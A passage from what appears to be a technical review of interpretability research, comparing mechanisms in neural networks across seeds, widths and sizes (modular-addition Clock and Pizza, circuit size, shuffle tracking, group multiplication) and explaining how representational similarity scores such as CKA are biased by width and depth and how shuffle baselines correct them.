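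This is the closest the modular-addition work comes to showing a mechanism that changes with size, but the evidence has limits. Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary from networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which included only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The change can also be partial. They think some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clock and others as Pizza. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, which faded as training went on.

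### The case for one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks arithmetic with a large modulus into arithmetic with smaller ones. Suppose the modulus is 91, or 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 meets both conditions.

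A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller moduli, but circles provide something similar. On a circle with frequency 15, four steps cover 60/59 of a turn, almost exactly one turn, so a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each frequency narrows the answer to a loose group of candidates, and several frequencies together single out one.

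McCracken and colleagues show that, under a simplified model of the logits, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. They then counted frequencies in plain networks, transformers with constant attention and transformers with ordinary attention, using moduli into the thousands. In all three, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus. They also took units from the original Models A and B and put the input numbers in their order around each unit's circle. In that order, units from both models respond with the same simple wave.

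McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as the whole network's strategy. They accept that networks with the same algorithm can differ in their lower-level mechanisms, much as breadth-first searches can store their lists of places to visit in different ways. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their central theorem about which inputs activate a unit. A perfect Clock and a perfect Pizza would both satisfy it, so satisfying it cannot show that Models A and B work alike in detail.

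The shared description excludes some networks. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus. For a modulus of 59, that is 29 frequencies, while the logarithm of 59 is about 4. The description also helps identify false differences. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with wider hidden layers tend to use fewer frequencies, so someone who only counts frequencies could mistake a change in their number for a new strategy.

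They offer a similar explanation for the lines and looping curves that Zhong and colleagues saw in some embeddings and took as signs of further algorithms. These shapes appear when a plot pairs directions with different frequencies, whereas directions with the same frequency give circles. This probably accounts for some of the strange plots, but it doesn't explain why so many networks failed the test for clean circles, because that test examines one direction at a time.

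### The same disc inside both models

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim: that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm and to equivalent representations inside the network. They start from a *simple neuron*, a unit whose input, before ReLU, is the sum of two waves:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

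The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, for a group of such units with the same frequency, the phases determine the shape of the representation.

- **Disc.** If φ = ψ in every unit, the whole group depends on just two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc.
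- **Torus.** If the phases differ, the group retains all four coordinates, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc.

Clock would instead produce a circle, with coordinates cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). A simple neuron cannot contribute to that circle because it never multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. The theorem therefore rules out Clock by assuming that neurons are simple, so the argument depends on how well simple neurons describe real ones.

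Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Models A and B and examined the units for one frequency in each. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, and the points formed a disc when plotted in those dimensions. Model B's units even responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with Pizza.

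To check whether this was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. If a unit's phases are equal, that pair lies on the line a = b. The two kinds of transformer had similar distributions of these pairs. Their maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance between distributions that is 0 for identical ones, was 0.02 to 0.03. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a plain network that receives the two embeddings side by side and produces a torus.

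McCracken and colleagues add evidence from an intervention. They replaced the first-layer units of transformers with fitted simple neurons, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. The networks' correct answers therefore did not depend on anything in those units that the simple neurons left out.

### How phases can imitate Clock

The simple-neuron model also shows why the logits are a poor guide to the steps that produced them. Take a very wide layer of simple neurons with evenly spread phases, and connect each unit to answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ + ψ). Averaging over the units gives these logits:

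| Phases | Logit for answer c |
|---|---|
| Equal (disc) | 2/(3π) · \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Independent (torus) | 4/(3π²) · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Apart from the constants, equal phases give the Pizza formula and independent phases give the Clock formula. The network with independent phases has no attention and never forms a circle of sums. Its ReLU units supply the needed product, because applying ReLU to the sum of two waves creates a product of the two, among other terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability that such a network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

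The average over phases is in effect an integral, and each unit supplies one sample of it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the plain layers of Pizza networks as numerical integration. Zhong and colleagues had checked every input and confirmed that these layers double the angle, but this did not show how they do it. In one simplified network, they had also found 44 units contributing to the computation for a single circle. Adding more units with the same pattern of phases makes the sum more accurate without changing the steps, so the mechanism is rescaled.

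Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance mainly detect whether the phases are equal. The plain network with side-by-side embeddings supports this conclusion, since it has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as Clock should. Someone who relied on these two scores would wrongly match that network to a Clock transformer.

### Which differences remain

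The differences between Models A and B remain in the reanalysis. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measurements on newly trained networks, using every combination of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither measurement sorted every network correctly. But for gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78, more than half of the 1.35 between the plain network that adds its embeddings and the one that keeps them side by side. For distance irrelevance, it was only 0.21. The 0.78 is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics." They also used different training settings, including a much weaker penalty on large weights, so the overlap among their networks does not show that the original ones overlapped as much.

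The disc also leaves one of the original results unexplained. On a disc, pairs of nearly opposite numbers lie close together around the center even when their sums differ, so a network that used only the disc should be less accurate on them. Yet when Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in Model B, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. The missing information may be in the last 1% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some units in transformers with ordinary attention carry an extra wave in a + b, as Clock would require, and they attribute it to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Attention seems to do some multiplication in these networks, but much less than a pure Clock would need.

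Whether there are two algorithms or one therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Models A and B | Plain networks: embeddings added or side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy of the whole network | Same | Same |
| Main shape of the first-layer representation | Same (disc) | Different (disc or torus) |
| Operations | Ordinary attention can add products in some units | Same, with different phases |

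The disc and the torus are different representations. The pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) fall on the same point of the disc but on different points of the torus, so the disc is not just a rotated torus. Models A and B differ less than this. Constant attention cannot form products between the inputs, so if Model B depends on such products, its mechanism has changed in the strict sense. The replacement experiment suggests that transformers of this kind do not need these products to be accurate. The evidence favors a largely shared mechanism with a small contribution from attention, so Model B can no longer be described as a pure Clock.

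Later papers have not settled whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites them as proof that several algorithms can solve one task, but also cites the work that unifies them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard trained transformer as using Clock.

The dispute also shows that, to call a difference between two mechanisms false, one has to show that one mechanism is a rescaled version of the other, or that removing the part that differs has no effect on the behavior in question. A description that fits both networks is not enough, given Sun and Toneva's proof about loose descriptions. To test the transition with width, one would fit the phases in narrow and wide networks on both sides of the boundary, then remove the extra wave in a + b from the narrow ones. If their logits then took on the Pizza pattern,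 the switch in scores would come from a product that the narrow networks use and the wide ones don't. If the logits stayed the same and only the phases differed, width would have changed the representation but not the operations.

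## How solutions vary with random seed, data and width

On other tasks too, networks of the same size can be equally accurate but differ internally. In 2020, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported that retrained copies of Google's language model BERT scored similarly on a standard test but differently on an outside one. That study compared the models' answers, and later studies have examined networks' internals. If a difference between a small and a large network is just as common between two networks of the same size, it can't be attributed to size.

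### Counting the parts that carry an answer

He and colleagues counted how many parts of a trained network carry the value that decides its answer. They patched a set S of units with activations from a second, "donor" input and recorded how often the network then gave the donor's answer. If μ_S is this success rate and τ is a chosen threshold, the *circuit size* is the number of parts in the smallest set that passes:

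M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

They first trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry six hidden values from each step to the next. The task was running parity, in which the network reports after every bit whether it has seen an odd number of ones so far. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks had a circuit size of two units, nineteen had three, and one had four.

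Networks that track parity with different numbers of units may still use the same algorithm. The parity so far is a single yes-or-no value, so one network could keep it in two units and another could spread it over three, while both flip it whenever a 1 arrives. The mechanism would then be rescaled, with several units sharing a role. The experiment shows where the value is stored but not how the network updates it.

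He and colleagues also counted attention heads on the indirect-object task in six language models with the same architecture. One was OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Stanford researchers trained the other five with one recipe and different seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

| Model | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Heads needed at τ = 0.90 | Heads needed at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
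| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |

The five Stanford models agree at only one of the two thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 would add a head to the count for seeds 49 and 343. The gap between GPT-2 small and the others is too wide for the choice of threshold to explain, but it can't be attributed to seed alone, because OpenAI used a different recipe. All three heads in GPT-2 small belong to the group that Wang and colleagues found steering attention away from the repeated name, so they may each perform part of the same function.

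The count can even change within one model. Over the second half of training, the success rate of the best pair in the seed 21 model went from 95.8% to 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and finally 96.3%. At a threshold of 95%, the measured circuit size therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Tracking only the count would suggest that the circuit grew and shrank, although the pair's success rate varied by less than three percentage points.

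Sampling error makes circuit size even less reliable. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts and read the circuit size off the estimates, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time. Near the threshold, the information distance D* is small and reliable answers require many interventions. Confirming that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. Reporting the best success rate for each number of heads is more informative than reporting only the circuit size.

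Some differences persist when the threshold changes. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, recalling a country's capital takes three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, two in the 1.5-billion model and three in the 3-billion model. The middle model needs one head fewer than the other two at thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. But there is only one model of each size, and the count doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, so the difference could easily come from the random seed.

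### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) describe a case where the steps themselves appear to differ. They found two mechanisms in language models they had trained to follow a row of three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles and report the arrangement after each one.

- **Associative algorithm.** The model combines neighboring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Each round doubles the length covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles.
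- **Parity-associative algorithm.** The model first works out whether the arrangement is an odd or an even number of swaps away from the start. It only has to count the odd shuffles, which it can do in a few early layers. With three objects, this cuts the six possible arrangements to three. The model then finds the rest of the answer by combining shuffles in a tree, as in the associative algorithm.

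To tell parity-associative models from associative ones, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence and then restored the original activations over part of the sequence. In parity-associative models, restoring activations in the middle layers could repair the rest of the answer but left the parity wrong, because the early layers had already passed the parity on. In associative models, parity and the rest of the answer recovered together. The attention heads also differed. With three objects, one head in a parity-associative model attended significantly more to odd shuffles at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most about 3% for any head in the associative model.

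These signs are necessary for each algorithm but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not sufficient to prove that a model uses it. Both mechanisms also use the tree. Still, duplicating or rotating the parts of an associative model would not give it a separate parity step, so at this level of description the mechanism has changed. Comparing only the last layers could produce a false match, because parity is also easy to read from the last layer of some associative models.

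Associative and parity-associative models can both be perfectly accurate at the lengths used in training, but associative models generally stay accurate on longer sequences. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models were all perfectly accurate on sequences of 25 shuffles. When Li and colleagues moved to sequences of 50, the two associative models stayed accurate, while the three parity-associative models at first did not.

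The models learned either an associative or a parity-associative algorithm, and the order of the training data alone could determine which. Architecture and starting weights also had a large effect, but model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

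### Three accounts of the same kind of network

A mechanism can also appear to change because different investigators studied it. In the group multiplication task, a network receives two shuffles of five objects and outputs the single shuffle equivalent to applying one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so a complete test covers 14,400 ordered pairs. Three teams studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on this task.

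Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. Each shuffle has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them with its ReLU units, and then multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each possible answer. The diagonal of this final product has the largest sum for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the Clock. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the hidden-layer directions that encode the main product matrix, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

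Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices. In their account, groups of units check whether an object that starts in place p ends in place q:

1. The shuffle that acts first moves the object from p to some place k. The unit assigns a number to k, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4.
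2. The other shuffle moves whatever is in some place m to q. The unit assigns the negative of the number for m.
3. The two numbers cancel exactly when k = m, which means that the object ends in q.

If the sum is positive, the object is somewhere else. ReLU discards negative sums, so other units with the signs reversed cover those. Together, the 25 combinations of p and q identify the whole shuffle. This account explains why the networks did even better when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one unit handle both positive and negative sums.

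*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both teams described real properties of individual units but not how the units work together. The four-by-four matrices that the networks use most often rearrange five evenly spaced vectors exactly as the shuffles rearrange five objects. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors. Its weights therefore follow the pattern of the matrices and depend only on where a shuffle sends one object.

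To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without running the network on every question. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time a complete test takes. The explanation based on object positions gave no guarantee for any network, though they note that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the position explanation cannot fit and got similar results, so those interventions are weak evidence for that explanation. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, so part of the dispute remains open.

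If one team had studied a small network and the other a large one, readers could have wrongly concluded from their rival explanations that the mechanism changes with size.

The networks differ in which matrices they use. Shuffles of five objects can be represented by several sets of matrices that no change of coordinates can turn into one another. Across 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks varied in which sets they learned and how many. Wu and colleagues explain part of the pattern by the number of units a complete circuit needs, which is at least 25 for the most common four-by-four set and 100 for a rarer set of the same dimension. A hidden layer with fewer than 100 units cannot hold the rarer circuit, so widening a network could change which matrices it learns without changing the general procedure.

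### Networks that stay the same as they widen

The best evidence for pure rescaling comes from Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image classifiers and language models at many widths using the *maximal update parametrization*, a set of rules that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that hidden features keep developing however wide the network is. Wide enough networks had the same loss throughout training on an easy image task and gave nearly the same scores to individual test images. Their hidden activity had similar distributions, and in language models the attention patterns became nearly identical as width grew.

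The width a network needs to match wider ones depends on the task. A width of 128 was enough for one pass through five million small images. Four passes through ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, required about 512, and one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles required about 4,000. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind.

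The theory behind these experiments treats each unit in a very wide layer as an independent draw from one distribution. Widening the layer then adds more draws, much as extra units in a Pizza network make its sum more accurate without changing the steps. But Vyas and colleagues compared the networks' outputs and activity and did not trace their steps. Bertram and colleagues showed that networks with similar activity can use it differently, so these results make it likely, but do not prove, that the mechanism stays the same.

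The agreement also depends on the training setup. Other ways of scaling the weights with width did not produce it, and repeated passes over a small dataset led to larger gaps between models of different widths. A difference between a narrow and a wide model may therefore come from how developers adjusted training for width.

Vyas and colleagues separated two reasons why narrow networks deviate from wide ones. One is random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Running more seeds measures this variation, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. The other is a systematic difference that remains after averaging, so even the average of many narrow networks does worse than a single wide one.

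### How many seeds a comparison needs

A *null baseline* is the score that a tool gives when two models share nothing relevant, or when nothing relevant has changed. To test for an effect of size, networks of the same size that differ only in their seed provide the second kind of baseline. If a tool measures as much difference between two small models as between a small and a large one, it has not detected an effect of size. Some tools, such as feature dictionaries, must also be trained with several seeds, because training the tool twice on the same model can give different results.

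GPT-2 models that track shuffles are about equally likely to learn an associative or a parity-associative mechanism, whatever their size. A randomly chosen small model and large model will therefore differ in mechanism about half the time, so a single pair provides no evidence about the effect of size. The clearest possible evidence would be a perfect split, in which all n small models use one mechanism and all n large models use the other. If size had no effect, and each mechanism appeared n times overall, the chance of a perfect split in either direction would be 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n models from 2n. That is 10% for three models of each size and 2.9% for four. Even a perfect split therefore needs four seeds per size to meet the usual 5% standard, and a less clear result needs more.

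Developers usually have only one large model. If size had no effect, that model's score would be equally likely to take any rank when grouped with the scores of n small models, so the chance of it falling outside their range would be 2/(n + 1). Reducing this to 5% takes 39 small models, or 19 if the developer predicts the direction in advance. Fewer are enough if the developer can assume a shape for the distribution of scores, or if the gap is many times larger than the spread between seeds. If variation shrinks with width, the small models' range will be too wide for a large model, so the test will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. Which of several distinct mechanisms a network learns may not become more predictable with width, and it did not in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

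Trott measured how much attention each head pays to the previous token, using his nine seeds per Pythia size. In every size, heads that specialize in this emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in each run explained 95% of the variation across all seeds, sizes and checkpoints. The positions of these heads in the network were less consistent.

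The pattern also varied systematically with size, appearing earlier, strengthening faster and reaching a higher peak in larger models. These differences are real, but they don't show that the steps have changed. Larger models generally have more heads, and the highest of many values tends to exceed the highest of a few, so the peak could rise with size even if the heads in all four sizes were alike.

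## Similarity scores for internal activity and how size distorts them

The studies of parity and shuffling each started from a guess about how the networks might work, but similarity scores don't require one. A researcher runs two networks on the same inputs, records the activity of one layer in each, and calculates a single number for how alike the recordings are. These scores seem well suited to comparing a small model with a large one because the layers can have different widths, but the networks' width and depth also affect the scores.

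### Five common measures

Let X be a table of one network's activity, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other network. Researchers usually start by subtracting each column's average.

- *Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) takes the dot product of every pair of inputs in each network, then measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. It ranges from 0 to 1.
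- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists, often by rank.
- *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.
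- *Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one set of points to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains. If the widths differ, zeros fill up the narrower table.
- *Mutual nearest neighbors* lists the k inputs closest to each input in each network and reports the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. With ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, the formula is:

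CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The measures differ in which changes to a network's activity they ignore:

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation; multiplying all activity by one factor |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation; multiplying all activity by one factor |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation; also overall scaling, if both tables are first brought to the same size |
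| CCA | Any invertible linear map |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Rotation, overall scaling, and anything else that preserves each input's neighbors |

Rotation here includes reflecting and reordering units. Many RSA studies define the distance between two inputs as one minus the correlation between their activity patterns, and a rotation can change this distance.

### Rescaled networks with low scores

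In the earlier linear network, the matrix G changed the three hidden vectors but not the outputs. The CKA between the two versions is only 0.46, and RSA with ranked Euclidean distances gives −0.87, both of which falsely indicate a difference. CCA gives 1, but this is uninformative because, with three inputs, it gives 1 for any two layers of two units whose activity varies in both dimensions.

Networks A and B, which solve XOR by different steps, have a CKA of 0.04 on the four test inputs. Their canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The correlation of 1 arises because both networks calculate the answer as a weighted sum of their hidden units. Networks that behave alike will generally share this signal just before the output, whatever steps came earlier.

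Duplicating units affects CKA only if some units are copied more times than others. Copying every unit the same number of times multiplies all the dot products by the same factor, so a model widened by HyperCloning still scores 1 against the original before any further training. But replacing one of A's two units with a hundred copies lowers the CKA with the original A to 0.75.

Units that cancel each other out can distort CKA more. If we insert B's units into A in canceling pairs, the enlarged network still works exactly like A, but its CKA is misleadingly low with A (0.25) and misleadingly high with B (0.98).

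CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is too much to ignore. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large directions. A measure that ignores scale scores a match in only the large directions the same as a match in only the small ones. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalization, a common operation that rescales units, is a linear map that changes a network's behavior. These are good reasons to consider scale when studying training, but if the next layer undoes a change of coordinates, the mechanism has not changed.

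Stricter measures do detect differences in how developers built their models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 image models trained on the same data. The stricter measures, RSA and linear CKA, best separated the models by architecture and training method. Predicting one model's activity from another's with an unrestricted linear map separated them less well. The experiment did not test whether the models' computational steps differed.

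### When one direction dominates

CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activity varies most. If one direction in each layer accounts for nearly all of that layer's variation, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly activity along those two directions is correlated across inputs.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image classifiers of many widths and depths and calculated CKA between all pairs of layers within each one. In wide or deep networks, a long run of layers had nearly identical representations, which they called *block structure*. The layers in a block shared one dominant direction, and removing it made most of the block disappear. Narrower networks also developed blocks when trained on less data, so block structure depends on a network's size relative to its training set.

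Block structure can make a large network look as if it has a new mechanism. Corresponding layers were similar across seeds in small networks without blocks, but in large networks the layers inside the block were highly dissimilar even between two networks of the same architecture. Someone who compared a small network with a large one would get a low score and might attribute it to size, but two large networks would also get a low score. The dominant direction may also matter little to the task, since Nguyen and colleagues could delete several parts of the network inside the block with little loss of accuracy.

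The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Davari and colleagues altered the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, while barely changing the networks' function. A surprising CKA score is therefore a reason to check which directions and inputs produced it before drawing conclusions about mechanism.

### Why wider networks look more alike

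If two layers of width d have activations that are all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their CKA is still above zero, and it rises with d.

- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, so its square averages n. The numerator is therefore about d²n.
- XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each about n, with squares of about n². It also has roughly d² other entries, whose squares average n. Together these come to dn² + d²n, and the same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator is about dn(n + d).

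Dividing gives:

CKA of unrelated representations ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, this baseline is 0.34 for two layers of width 512, 0.80 for two layers of width 4,096, and about 0.52 for one of each. Someone who didn't know this could conclude that large models are far more similar to each other than small ones are, even though none of the layers have anything in common. Reducing the baseline at width 4,096 to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs.

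Real activity usually varies mainly along fewer directions than there are units, so its baseline tends to be lower than the formula gives for the full width. The gap depends on the model, so a fixed threshold for a "high" CKA is unreliable.

Width can also inflate the similarity score of networks that do share something, hiding a real difference between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that if two representations share a fixed amount of signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays the same. For example, if the true CKA is 0.25, the score measured with 1,000 inputs is about 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

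Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations. This may well be true, and it fits the consistency across widths that Vyas and colleagues found, but uncorrected CKA would tend to rise with width even if the representations were no more similar.

Procrustes similarity between unrelated representations also rises with width, while RSA stays near zero. For mutual nearest neighbors, the expected score between unrelated representations is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for k = 10 neighbors among n = 1,024 inputs.

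A more basic problem with CCA is that it ignores all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that does this gives the same score to every representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. With that many units, some linear map can turn any such set of vectors into any other. Variants of CCA that first discard minor directions partly avoid this, but their scores depend on how many directions the researcher keeps.

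*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether networks whose representations differed more also differed more in what they could do. On language tasks, a weighted form of CCA tracked these differences less well than CKA and Procrustes did. On image tasks, weighted CCA could not be calculated because there were fewer inputs than dimensions. The survey found no measure that did best on every test of this kind.

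### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score will be by chance.

The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and the largest has 36, so comparing two models of the smallest size gives 36 layer pairs, and comparing two of the largest gives 1,296. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected inflation is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. That limit is 41% higher for the deeper models. Neighboring layers tend to be alike, so there are fewer independent chances than pairs, but the inflation still grows with depth. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the two distortions add up.

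### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth by measuring the baseline directly. To compare two models with 200 shuffles at a 5% significance level:

1. Run both models on the same inputs, calculate the similarity of every pair of layers, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for the second model only, so that its activity for one input is matched with the first model's activity for another. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
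3. Recalculate all the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 200 shuffled scores. Sort them together with the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 values as the threshold τ.
5. Calculate the corrected score, (real score − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace a negative result with 0.

A shuffle keeps each model's width, depth and pattern of activity, but removes any link between the two models' responses to the same input. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured scores were 0.50 and 0.85, and the random baselines were 0.34 and 0.80. If we use those baselines in place of τ, both widths give a corrected score of about 0.25. (The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average baseline, so the corrected score would be slightly lower.)

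Shuffling should come before choosing the best pair. In tests on random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the score. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several questions are about the same passage, for example, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping.

Gröger and colleagues used the correction to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on similar representations even if some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they then calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability:

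| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Unbiased CKA removes most of the effect of width by leaving out each input's dot product with itself. The trend it still showed before the correction may have come from choosing the best layers. Linear CKA and Procrustes still show a trend after the correction, though a weaker one, and the Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs.

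The overlap between language and vision models in which inputs are near neighbors was almost unchanged after correction, and it was still greater for more capable language models. But a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between near neighbors fell to about zero, so the models did not match in how close those inputs are.

### What the correction does not test

The shuffles give a null baseline, the score expected from models that share nothing relevant. Scoring above it shows that two models' activity is related, but not that they use the same mechanism. All 204 pairs scored above the baseline, although one model in each pair processed images and the other text. Two models' activity can easily be related because, for example, both represent the topic of an input, even if they use that information differently.

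To look for a changed mechanism, a developer still needs to calculate the baseline from models of the same size with different seeds, using corrected scores.

Even then, a real change may not alter the score. The digit classifiers that Bertram and colleagues trained with specialized units had the same average CKA as the ordinary ones. A different measure did separate them. It treats each *unit* as a point, placed according to the inputs it responds to, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. Similarity on this measure was 0.96 among ordinary networks and 0.50 for the specialized ones. The method can compare clouds with different numbers of points, but this experiment didn't vary the networks' width.

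### Similar activity on problems that models fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found higher similarity scores on problems that most models failed than on problems that most models solved. One might expect the reverse if a high score meant that models reason alike. The study tested 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Its main results come from 14 of the models, and the two largest served as a check.

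The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

Usama and Chang then divided each model at the first layer where a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activity, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models take in problems similarly but reason about them differently.

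The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Usama and Chang did not correct CKA for width, and they used few inputs. For random activity spread evenly over 3,000 units, the CKA baseline would be 0.94 with 201 problems and 0.93 with 224. The baseline for real activity is lower by an unknown amount, so the scores of 0.897 and 0.830 are weak evidence of how much the models share. The slightly different number of problems can't explain the gap between the scores. Agreement measured by mutual nearest neighbors, which has a baseline of only 2% to 5% here, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584).

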